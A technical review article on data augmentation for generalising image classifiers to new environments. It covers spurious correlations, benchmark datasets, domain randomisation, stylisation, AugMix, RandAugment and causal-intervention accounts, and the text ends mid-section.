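# Data augmentation that simulates new environments: how far it improves generalisation, and where it fails

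## Environments, spurious features and three kinds of shift

Data augmentation is a machine learning technique in which developers add altered or newly generated examples to a model's training data. They usually keep each example's label, the answer the model should give. For instance, they may mirror a photograph, change its colours or paste its subject onto another background. One purpose is to help the model generalise to conditions that the original data did not cover, such as a new hospital or camera.

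A standard example of poor generalisation concerns photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a model trained on these photographs can tell the animals apart almost perfectly by the colour of the ground. A model that relies on ground colour will fail on a cow standing on sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but the failure also occurs in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

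An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as a particular hospital, camera or country. Many papers call it a "domain". A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as grass in pictures of cows. Which features are spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of classifying landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a duck is spurious if the goal is to sort birds by anatomy, but if the goal is to sort them by habitat, the water is relevant and the anatomy is spurious. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, for instance when one photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds.

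In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new examples from the same conditions as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on examples from different conditions. Beery and her co-authors measured both using camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from those locations and 41.04% of photographs from nine other locations in the same region. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error rate still more than doubled with most of the background gone. They had trained with random crops, mirror images and colour distortion, but these common alterations did not close the gap.

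### Why ordinary training learns the background

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over all training examples. This average does not reflect which feature the model used to get an answer right. If 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" classifies 95% of the photographs correctly. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions does not change the rule's accuracy.

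The remaining 5%, the cows on sand and the camels on grass, are the minority groups, the training examples that break the usual link between label and spurious feature. The grass rule gets all of them wrong. Researchers therefore split the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. The grass rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

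A rule based on the animal's shape would get all 100 photographs right, so it is not obvious why training would produce a different rule. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes two earlier explanations and finds them incomplete. The first is that shape predicts the label imperfectly, because some animals are blurred or half hidden, and the background supplies information that shape lacks. The second is that both features predict the label perfectly but the background is simpler, and gradient descent (repeated small corrections to the model) tends to learn simple features before complicated ones. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the second explanation, in which ERM favours whichever feature is easier to learn when the label and the spurious feature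 go together closely.

Nagarajan and his co-authors built tasks in which neither account applies. They sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, chose a representation in which a straight boundary separated the classes perfectly, and attached an extra number to each image to represent a background colour. They varied how often this number matched the class in training, from half the time to always, and reversed the relationship at test time. The more often the number had matched the class in training, the lower test accuracy fell, even though the digit alone was always enough for a perfect score. They trace the failure to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, and prove that on easy tasks without either imbalance, the linear classifiers they study ignore the spurious feature. A clear and sufficient signal from the animal's shape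 therefore does not by itself prevent a model from relying on the background, and preventing this requires a change to the data, as in augmentation, or to the training procedure.

### Three ways in which test data can differ

Test conditions can differ from training conditions in several ways, and augmentation does not address them all equally well. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separate three kinds of shift and use them to organise a comparison of more than 85,000 trained models. They describe an image by its attributes, such as shape and colour, and assume that the process that turns attributes into pixels stays fixed, while the mix of attributes changes between training and test. In the test data, every combination of attributes is equally common.

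A model that must tell circles from squares, whatever their colour, can face three kinds of shift. Under a spurious correlation, nearly all the training circles are red and nearly all the squares are blue, but in the test data either shape may have either colour. Under low-data drift, colour is unrelated to shape, but one colour is rare in training. For example, the training data contain thousands of red and blue shapes and only a few green ones, while a third of the test shapes are green. With unseen data, green shapes appear only in the test data. Wiles and her co-authors treat this as the extreme case of low-data drift. They require at least two colours in training, because red shapes alone provide no evidence that colour can vary while shape stays the same.

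Repainting shapes at random removes the spurious correlation between colour and shape. Half the circles become blue and half the squares red, so the rule "red means circle" falls from nearly perfect accuracy to chance, while the shape labels stay correct. The data already contain both shapes and both colours, which is all this requires. The augmentation must change the spurious attribute. Flipping images leaves the correlation as strong as before, because a mirrored red circle is still a red circle. The augmentation must also preserve the label, and repainting would make many labels wrong if the task were to name the colour.

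In low-data drift, the training set has only a few examples of some kind, such as green shapes. Showing the model those few shapes more often adds no new examples, but recolouring some of the plentiful red and blue shapes green does. If accuracy on green shapes then rises, the reason may be only that the model has trained on more of them, and it may still be just as sensitive to colour.

Unseen data are harder to handle because the training set contains no green shapes. A program that learns to repaint shapes from the training images can produce only red and blue ones. A developer who expects green can add it by hand, but then green is no longer unseen. Otherwise, the developer can only hope that a model trained on the same circle in red, in blue and in mixtures of the two will stop using colour altogether. It may not, because the training loss rewards equal treatment of red and blue but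 does not constrain the model's output for green.

### The datasets and their scores

Five image datasets recur in the research on this subject. Two of them are built around a spurious correlation.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the sizes of the four training groups:

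| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and the main score is worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and her co-authors trained a standard network with ERM and measured 60.0% accuracy on the worst group and 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the training settings. It fell to 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights and was 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9% for their own ERM baseline. A method's gain over ERM on Waterbirds therefore means little unless both were trained in the same study.

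Arjovsky and his co-authors made Coloured MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the labels of a random quarter of the images, so no rule based on shape can exceed 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while the same method on greyscale copies reached 73.0% at test. Guessing would give 50%, so a score far below that is direct evidence that the model follows colour. Few other datasets show this so clearly, but few are as artificial, since colour predicts the training labels better than the digit itself does.

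The other three test a model on environments absent from training. Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark assembled from real applications. Camelyon17 has about 450,000 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model must predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data, a fourth is used to choose settings, and the fifth, whose slides look least like the others, is the test. The hospitals differ in their patients and scanners, but mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes its colour. The score is average accuracy over equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. ERM scored 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital.

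Koh and his co-authors point out that such a gap can mislead, because the test hospital's slides might be harder to read. They checked by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides was a large part of the problem. The test score also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over ten runs. Many runs are therefore needed to establish a difference of a few points between methods on this dataset.

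iWildCam holds 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries. The model must choose among 182 classes, one of which is "empty", and faces 48 cameras at test that it did not meet in training. Cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and background, and also in which animals pass by, so the dataset combines unseen backgrounds with links between place and species that may not hold elsewhere. The score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the animals that it finds; macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. ERM scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, since common animals and empty frames dominate it.

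Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, created PACS because they found earlier benchmarks, which contained only photographs, too easy. Its 9,991 images show seven categories, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles, which serve as the environments. There are 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches (*Fuse and Attend*, 2022). Researchers usually train on three styles, measure accuracy on the fourth, repeat this for each style and average the four results, as in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020). Koh and his co-authors consider shifts such as the one from cartoons to photographs useful for controlled study but unlike most shifts that occur in deployment, and they warn that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to another.

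Augmentation can raise a model's score on any of these datasets, but researchers disagree about what the improvement means. Augmentation may stop the model from depending on a spurious feature, and the model should then also cope with backgrounds, stains and styles that nobody simulated. Or it may only add to the conditions the model has seen, so that the model depends on the spurious feature again as soon as the test data fall outside those conditions.

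## The case for training on very wide random variation

If training conditions vary enough, a developer may not need to know which features are spurious. The real world would be just one more variation, and a model that copes with all the others should cope with it too. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed this hypothesis for robots trained in a simulator.

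### Randomised simulators

A simulator produces labelled images easily, but they differ from what a real camera records. Tobin and his co-authors addressed this by making the simulated images vary widely instead of making them more realistic. This method is known as domain randomisation.

Their task was to find an object on a table from a single camera image. A network received the image and returned the object's coordinates. For every training image, the simulator drew the following at random:

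- the positions and textures of the objects on the table, including up to ten objects that the network had to ignore
- the textures of the table, floor, robot and surroundings
- the number, position and direction of the lights
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the noise added to the image

Each texture was a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard, so nothing looked like wood or metal. Because the colours changed from image to image, only an object's shape and size could identify it.

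The researchers then tested the detectors on 480 webcam photographs, without having trained them on real images of the scene. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

The variety of textures mattered more than the number of training images. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell significantly when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. Varying the textures, lights and camera did not make up for leaving the extra objects out of training, which raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

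*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the method a mathematical form. Let x stand for the properties that matter, such as an object's position, and e for those that do not, such as its texture. The simulator draws x and e independently and renders an image o(x, e) with label y. Training minimises the average loss ℓ over all these draws:

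L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ ℓ(o(x, e), y) ]

If y does not depend on e, this loss favours a model that ignores e. Unlike in a dataset such as Waterbirds, x and e are independent here. A simulator can pair any object with any surroundings, so the training data contain no spurious correlation.

Augmenting photographs gives less control than randomising a simulator. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes data augmentation as a similar method that can change only the finished image. For example, a program can darken a photograph, but it cannot easily show how the scene would look with the lamp in a different place.

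Even in a simulator, engineers rarely choose the variation without reference to real conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that they usually begin by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it against measurements. This makes the random variations around that starting point more likely to include the real conditions.

### Widening the ranges automatically

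Tobin and his co-authors set the ranges by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand, first to turn a block to a requested orientation and then to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, gives each property of the simulator, such as friction or the size of the cube, a lower and an upper limit. For the control network, both limits start at a value calibrated on the real robot, so there is no variation at first. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

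1. It picks one property, sets it to one of its limits and draws the others at random from their current ranges.
2. It measures how well the network performs under these conditions.
3. Once it has enough measurements for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards.

The researchers measured the overall width of the ranges by averaging log(upper limit − lower limit) over all properties. They ran ten trials of each network on the real hand with the block. Each trial ended at the first failure or after 50 successful turns.

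| Ranges | Width | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | at most −0.348 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 0.305 | longer, with more computing power | 45.0 | 16.0 |
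| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Success on the robot rose with the width of the ranges, as the view predicts. Training time also rose, so the automatic runs alone can't show how much each contributed. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because those two networks trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with wider ranges achieved five times as many successes on the robot. Widening the ranges gradually may have helped. In a separate test in simulation, networks that trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly.

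Randomisation also mattered for the separate network that located the cube in camera images. Without it, this network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. Randomisation raised the error in simulation to 6.5° but cut the error in reality to 7.8°.

For the Rubik's cube, software worked out the moves and the robot hand had to carry them out. A full scramble, which is as hard as a full solution, takes 43 successful turns and flips. The best network, using a cube with built-in sensors, averaged 26.8 successful moves and completed all 43 in two of ten trials. A network trained with manually set ranges of random variation averaged 1.8.

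The researchers also tested the network in conditions they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The network still completed several turns and flips in each case. These results support training on very wide random variation, but the researchers did not measure how much performance fell.

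They argue that very diverse training taught the control network, which had a memory, to work out its current conditions and adjust to them, whereas in the formula above the model learns to ignore e. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers changed the physics partway through a trial, flips slowed and then sped up again. The researchers could also predict from the network's memory, with an accuracy above 80%, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. An ordinary image classifier has no memory and makes a single prediction per picture, so this mechanism cannot explain gains on the image datasets.

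### Replacing texture with the style of paintings

Researchers have developed several ways to add variety to photographs without a simulator. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, a copy of its test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, which is a model's error on each type of corruption divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, then averaged across the types. Lower scores are better.

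Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested whether such networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

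They then built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The procedure has three steps. A network converts the photograph c and the painting s into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain visual patterns occur. A formula then gives each of the photograph's maps the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map from the painting:

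AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Finally, a second network turns the result back into an image. Outlines mostly survive, but the texture now comes from the painting and carries no information about the label.

To check this, the researchers used a network that can examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. When they trained and tested it on ordinary ImageNet, the right class was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time. This fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the stylised version.

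After training on the stylised images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the 15 corruptions appeared in training. Shape preference and robustness increased together, but this does not show that one caused the other. A network trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for standard training and 74.6% for training on both.

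These results are from 2018, but the technique is still in use. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, applied it to both real photographs and images from a generative model. They reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of small, corrupted images in ten classes. The stylised images scored much worse than the unstylised ones on a standard measure of realism, yet training on them worked better. This fits Tobin's finding that training images need not look real. The method combined well with some other augmentations but not all, so adding another source of variety does not always help.

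### Random chains of simple operations

Some earlier studies had found that networks trained on one kind of distortion learned to handle that distortion and little else. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, responded with a method that rarely produces the same alteration twice. For each training image, it does the following:

1. It creates three altered copies. Each copy goes through a chain of one to three operations chosen at random, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels.
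2. It blends the three copies into one image, using random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original: x_augmix = m · x_original + (1 − m) · x_altered, where m is a random number between 0 and 1.

The blending has a purpose. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, while a blend stays close to the original. The method produces two such images and adds a consistency penalty, which punishes the model for giving different outputs for an image and its altered copies:

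loss = L(p_original, y) + λ · JS(p_original; p_augmix1; p_augmix2)

Here L is the ordinary loss, each p is the model's list of class probabilities for one version of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three lists differ from their average.

Hendrycks and his co-authors removed every operation that overlapped with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes to contrast and brightness. The mean corruption error still fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and the error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylised images reduced the corruption error further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

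They also measured what each part contributed on CIFAR-10-C, where standard training had an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone lowered it to 17.0%, adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%. Random variety therefore accounted for more than half of the gain. It accounted for less on ImageNet-C, where a scheme with the same operations but without blending or the penalty reached only 76.1. Variety helped in both cases, but the complete method did much better, so the results support a weaker claim than the view makes.

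### Random choice at a single strength

Before 2019, developers who wanted a good mixture of operations could run an automatic search over many possible policies, which took a lot of compute. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search with two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N operations at random from a list of 14, each with equal probability, and applies them all at the same strength M. With N = 2, there are 14², or 196, possible sequences. A developer tries a few values of N and M and keeps the best.

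The method reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. The same network scored 84.0% with basic augmentation and 84.4% with a policy found by search. These results show that random choice can replace careful selection, but they don't show that it helps under new conditions, because the test images were ordinary ones.

Cubuk and his co-authors also found that the best strength depends on the model and the data, so the widest variation available is not always the best choice. Larger networks and networks trained on more images did best with stronger distortion. The researchers had expected small datasets to need the strongest distortion, and suggest that heavy distortion may obscure the signal when there are few examples.

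### Alterations that raise the model's loss

Random sampling may spend much of its effort on alterations that the model already handles. Adversarial augmentation searches for difficult ones instead. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, aim for the model θ whose loss is lowest in the worst case, over all data distributions P that lie close to the training distribution P₀:

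min over θ of max over P near P₀ of E_P [ loss(θ; x, y) ]

"Close" refers to distance in the model's internal features, not in pixels. Their method alternates between training the model and adding altered examples that are hard for the current model. It needs data from only one environment. They report better performance on several unseen environments, both in recognising digits and labelling every pixel of a scene.

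Like random augmentation, this approach does not require the developer to name the spurious feature. But it trains for the worst case only among distributions near the training data, and these may not include a very different environment.

### When variation is too strong

Wider variation also produces more harmful alterations. A photograph can become so dark or distorted that its label no longer applies. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2024), Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues measured the benefits and harms on five datasets, including PACS and a set of camera-trap photographs. They followed the usual procedure for PACS, holding out each environment in turn.

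ERM with mild augmentation scored 64.2% on average. A scheme that applies one random operation to each image at a random strength scored 64.7%, and widening its range of strengths raised this to 65.0%. The effect of widening varied by dataset. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6% on PACS but fell from 44.0% to 43.7% on DomainNet, the largest of the five. Widening also lowered average accuracy in familiar environments, from 84.4% to 84.0%.

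Their remedy is to make a mild and a strong version of each image and train on whichever has the higher reward:

R = (1 − λ) · R_div − λ · R_con

R_div is the current model's loss on the image, and R_con is the loss of a second model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the current model's. The reward is therefore high when the current model does badly on an image but the averaged model does well. Such an image is difficult but probably still recognisable. If both models do badly, the alteration may have destroyed the content.

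This rejection rule mainly helped in familiar environments, where accuracy recovered to 84.5%. In new environments, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 65.2%. Using the averaged model for the final predictions, which changes the weights and not the images, produced a larger gain, to 67.0%.

Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, propose a different reason why random augmentation can help less than expected. Two alterations of the same image may push the model's weights in opposite directions, so that learning from one partly undoes what was learned from the other. They argue mathematically that the more the alterations vary, the less the resulting weight updates align.

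Training a network on one variation can make it worse at another it has already learned. In one experiment, a network was trained on handwritten digits rotated by 45°, then trained again on the same digits at either the same angle or a different one. Accuracy on the first set stayed at 98.7% when the angle was the same, but was 92.1% when the angles differed by 30°, 53.2% at 60° and 25.2% at 90°. The share of weights that the two sets pushed in opposite directions rose from 26% to 34%. But this test is harsher than normal augmentation, which mixes different alterations throughout training instead of presenting one after the other.

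Their fix is to save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The method later finds the 80% of weights that have changed the most since the last copy and replaces each with the average of its old and new values. They trained on a single environment from each dataset, such as the photographs in PACS, and tested on the others:

| Dataset | ERM | RandAugment | RandAugment with weight averaging |
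|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.39% | 49.45% | 58.38% |
| Digits | 49.29% | 71.84% | 78.92% |
| Office-Home | 53.90% | 50.01% | 59.46% |
| VLCS | 76.87% | 72.44% | 78.17% |
| Terra Incognita | 20.55% | 23.21% | 26.12% |

On Office-Home and VLCS, random augmentation alone gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. Adding weight averaging raised accuracy above the no-augmentation level on both, but this does not prove that forgetting caused the drop, because averaging can stabilise training in other ways. Averaging all the weights gave almost the same accuracy on Office-Home (59.23%) as averaging only those that had changed most. A more direct test was to store earlier altered images and show them to the network again. This raised accuracy on PACS from 49.45% to 52.23%, which suggests that forgetting explains part of the shortfall.

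### What the view predicts

If wide variation is enough, accuracy in new environments should rise as developers add more kinds of alteration or widen their ranges while keeping the amount of training constant. The gains should also extend to conditions nobody anticipated. For example, a network trained with random rotations and painting styles should do better on microscope slides from an unfamiliar hospital, even if no alteration imitated that hospital's stain. Gains that appeared only where the test conditions resembled one of the alterations would count against this view.

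Strong spurious correlations are a particularly hard test for wide random variation. In the Waterbirds dataset, random changes to whole photographs leave the link between bird and background intact. Placing each bird on a random background would break the link, but the developer must already know that the background is the problem. Wide random variation was appealing because it was supposed to work without that knowledge.

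## The case for augmentation as a simulated intervention

In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) use a causal model to explain why some augmentations break a spurious correlation and others do not. They argue that a useful augmentation imitates an experiment in which someone changes the surroundings but not the object.

### A causal model of environment and label

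The model has six variables:

- c, a hidden common cause, such as the country where someone took the photograph
- d, the environment, such as the landscape
- y, the label, such as "cow"
- h_d, the features that the environment produces, such as the colour and texture of the ground
- h_y, the features that the label produces, such as the animal's shape
- x, the image, which depends on both sets of features: x = f(h_d, h_y)

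The hidden cause affects both d and y. A photograph from Switzerland is more likely than most to show a cow and to show green pasture. Green pasture therefore predicts the label, although it does not make the animal a cow. As a result, a model trained with ERM will probably use h_d as well as h_y.

An experimenter could break the link between landscape and animal by choosing the landscape independently of the animal, for instance by taking cows to a desert. This is an intervention, written do(d). The hidden cause no longer influences the landscape, so the landscape carries no information about the label: p(y | do(d)) = p(y). Spreading sand over a pasture would also break the link, by intervening on the features alone, written do(h_d).

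Both experiments have to happen before anyone takes the picture. Ilse and colleagues argue that augmentation can produce much the same data afterwards, by giving h_d random values in existing images. Random values are easier to produce than one fixed value, because a program must measure h_d in each image before it can set them all to the same value. They cite research on microscope slides in which random colour changes worked better than converting all slides to a standard colour.

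### When an alteration counts as an intervention

The imitation is exact if the alteration, aug, satisfies this condition:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

The function f turns features into an image. Altering that image with aug must give the same result as replacing the environment's features with random ones, written do(h_d), and then applying f to these and the unchanged h_y. Ilse and his co-authors call this requirement intervention-augmentation equivariance.

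For example, suppose an input is a list of three numbers. The environment contributes (5, 1, 0) and the label adds 2 to every number, so the input is (7, 3, 2). Shuffling it to (2, 7, 3) meets the condition because the result is the input that would have arisen if the environment had contributed (0, 5, 1). If the label added 2 only to the first number, a shuffle could move that 2 to another position. The shuffle would then fail the condition because it would change the label's features as well as the environment's.

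Random rotation can be a suitable augmentation for one image dataset and harmful for another. In Rotated MNIST, the environments are four angles at which handwritten digits appear. Rotating a digit by a random angle simulates how it would look in another environment and mostly preserves the evidence for the label, although a 6 can end up looking like a 9. In PACS, animals and people are usually upright, and a model can use this to recognise them. Random rotation removes that clue, and Ilse and his co-authors report that it sharply reduced accuracy, even though a rotated dog is still correctly labelled as a dog.

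### Choosing alterations by how well they hide the environment

The researchers turned the causal model into a selection algorithm. It starts from a list of ten alterations, including changes of hue, rotations and flips, and has three steps:

1. Divide the data from the training environments into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each alteration, train a classifier to name the environment of an image, applying the alteration during training. Measure its accuracy on the validation part.
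3. Average the accuracy over five runs. Keep the alteration with the lowest accuracy, and any others within its standard error.

The reasoning is that if a classifier can no longer identify the environment, the alteration has removed the features the environment produced. The final model is then trained with ERM on images altered in the selected ways.

On Rotated MNIST the algorithm worked as intended. Rotation lowered the classifier's accuracy to 64.7%, while every other alteration left it above 88%. The algorithm chose changes of hue and small shifts of position for Coloured MNIST, and changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue for PACS. The researchers then measured accuracy in environments absent from training:

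| Dataset | ERM | All ten alterations | Selected alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 17.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 58.8% | 74.9% |

On two of the three datasets, using all ten alterations was worse than using none, even though the ten included the helpful ones. This is evidence against the view that wide random variation is enough. The score on Coloured MNIST is close to 75%, the most that any rule based on shape can achieve.

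The results support careful selection more than this method of selecting. On Coloured MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% for every alteration. The two training environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, so even a perfect classifier would reach only about 52.5%. The algorithm preferred hue to brightness because of a 0.15 percentage point difference. On PACS, the classifier still named the style correctly at least 96% of the time after every alteration. Random colours therefore hid very little of what separates a sketch from a painting, yet they raised the model's accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%. Colour may have been the feature that the model relied on most, but the classifier's accuracy does not show this.

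The algorithm also has no step that protects the label's features. Turning every image black, for example, would hide the environment perfectly but also erase those features. The researchers avoided this by choosing the strength of each alteration by hand.

### What the developer has to know

Ilse and his co-authors acknowledge that developers usually cannot check whether the condition holds. An alteration may miss some of the environment's features or damage some of the label's. They simulated both problems with ten features, five from the environment and five from the label, and added strong noise to some of them. When all five environment features and no label features received noise, a linear regression predicted as well as one that used only the label's features. Noise on three or four environment features was enough to improve on ordinary regression. In some cases, predictions still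 improved when label features also received noise. An imperfect alteration can therefore help if it weakens the spurious features more than the useful ones.

Developers still need to know roughly which features should affect the prediction and which should not. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that every algorithm needs some knowledge beyond the training data. They construct two families of environments that share one member. Each family has a predictor that is right 90% of the time in all of its environments, but no single model beats chance in every environment of both families. Training data from the shared environment cannot show which family the test data will come from, so any algorithm trained on them will score 50% or less in at least one environment of one of the families. Wide random variation also requires extra knowledge, because its success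 depends on which alterations the developer includes.

Some augmentations rely on knowledge of the label's features instead of the environment's. Puli et al. cut bird photographs into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps the background's colours and textures. A model trained on the shuffled images has to rely mostly on the background. They then trained a second model on the original photographs, giving more weight to those the first model got wrong. On Waterbirds, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 72.0% for ERM. The same weighting method reached 86.5% when its first model was trained on ordinary photographs, so the shuffling accounts for only a small part of the gain.

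### The effect of keeping unaltered originals

Even a perfect alteration breaks the link only in the images that receive it. Suppose the background agrees with the label in a share p of the training images, and the developer gives a share q of the images one of two backgrounds at random. Half of the altered images will agree by chance, so the overall agreement is:

(1 − q)p + q/2

With p = 0.95, agreement falls only to 0.725 at q = 0.5 and to 0.545 at q = 0.9. It reaches 0.5, where the background has no predictive value, only at q = 1. Adding one altered copy of every original is the same as setting q to 0.5, and adding nine is the same as setting it to 0.9. More copies weaken the correlation but never remove it while the originals stay in the training set. Nagarajan and his co-authors showed in their digit experiments that a weaker correlation can still matter.

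A developer who knows each image's background can avoid this problem by adding one copy of each image with its background swapped for the opposite one. The background agrees with the label in a fraction p of the originals and 1 − p of the copies, which averages to 0.5 for any p.

Both calculations assume that the model cannot distinguish altered images from originals. If pasted birds have visible edges, a model could ignore the background in images with such edges and keep using it in all others, including real test photographs. Altering every image prevents this, but then the model never trains on a natural one. The network that Geirhos and his co-authors trained only on stylised images did much worse on ordinary photographs than the one they trained on both kinds.

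### Augmentation as a soft intervention

In the model of Ilse and his co-authors, the label produces some of the input's features. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study problems in which the input X influences the outcome Y, while a hidden cause C influences both:

X = τ(Y, C, N_X)
Y = f(X) + ε(C) + N_Y

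The function f is the true effect of X on Y, τ is the process that generates X, and N_X and N_Y are random noise. Letting τ depend on Y allows for feedback from the outcome to the input. Ordinary regression attributes some of C's influence to X, an error called confounding bias.

Suppose an alteration has a random parameter G, such as an angle, and never changes the true effect, so f(GX) = f(X). Replacing the process τ with Gτ would then produce exactly the same distribution as the altered data. This replacement is a soft intervention because it changes how X is generated but leaves X dependent on the hidden cause. Setting X independently would remove that dependence.

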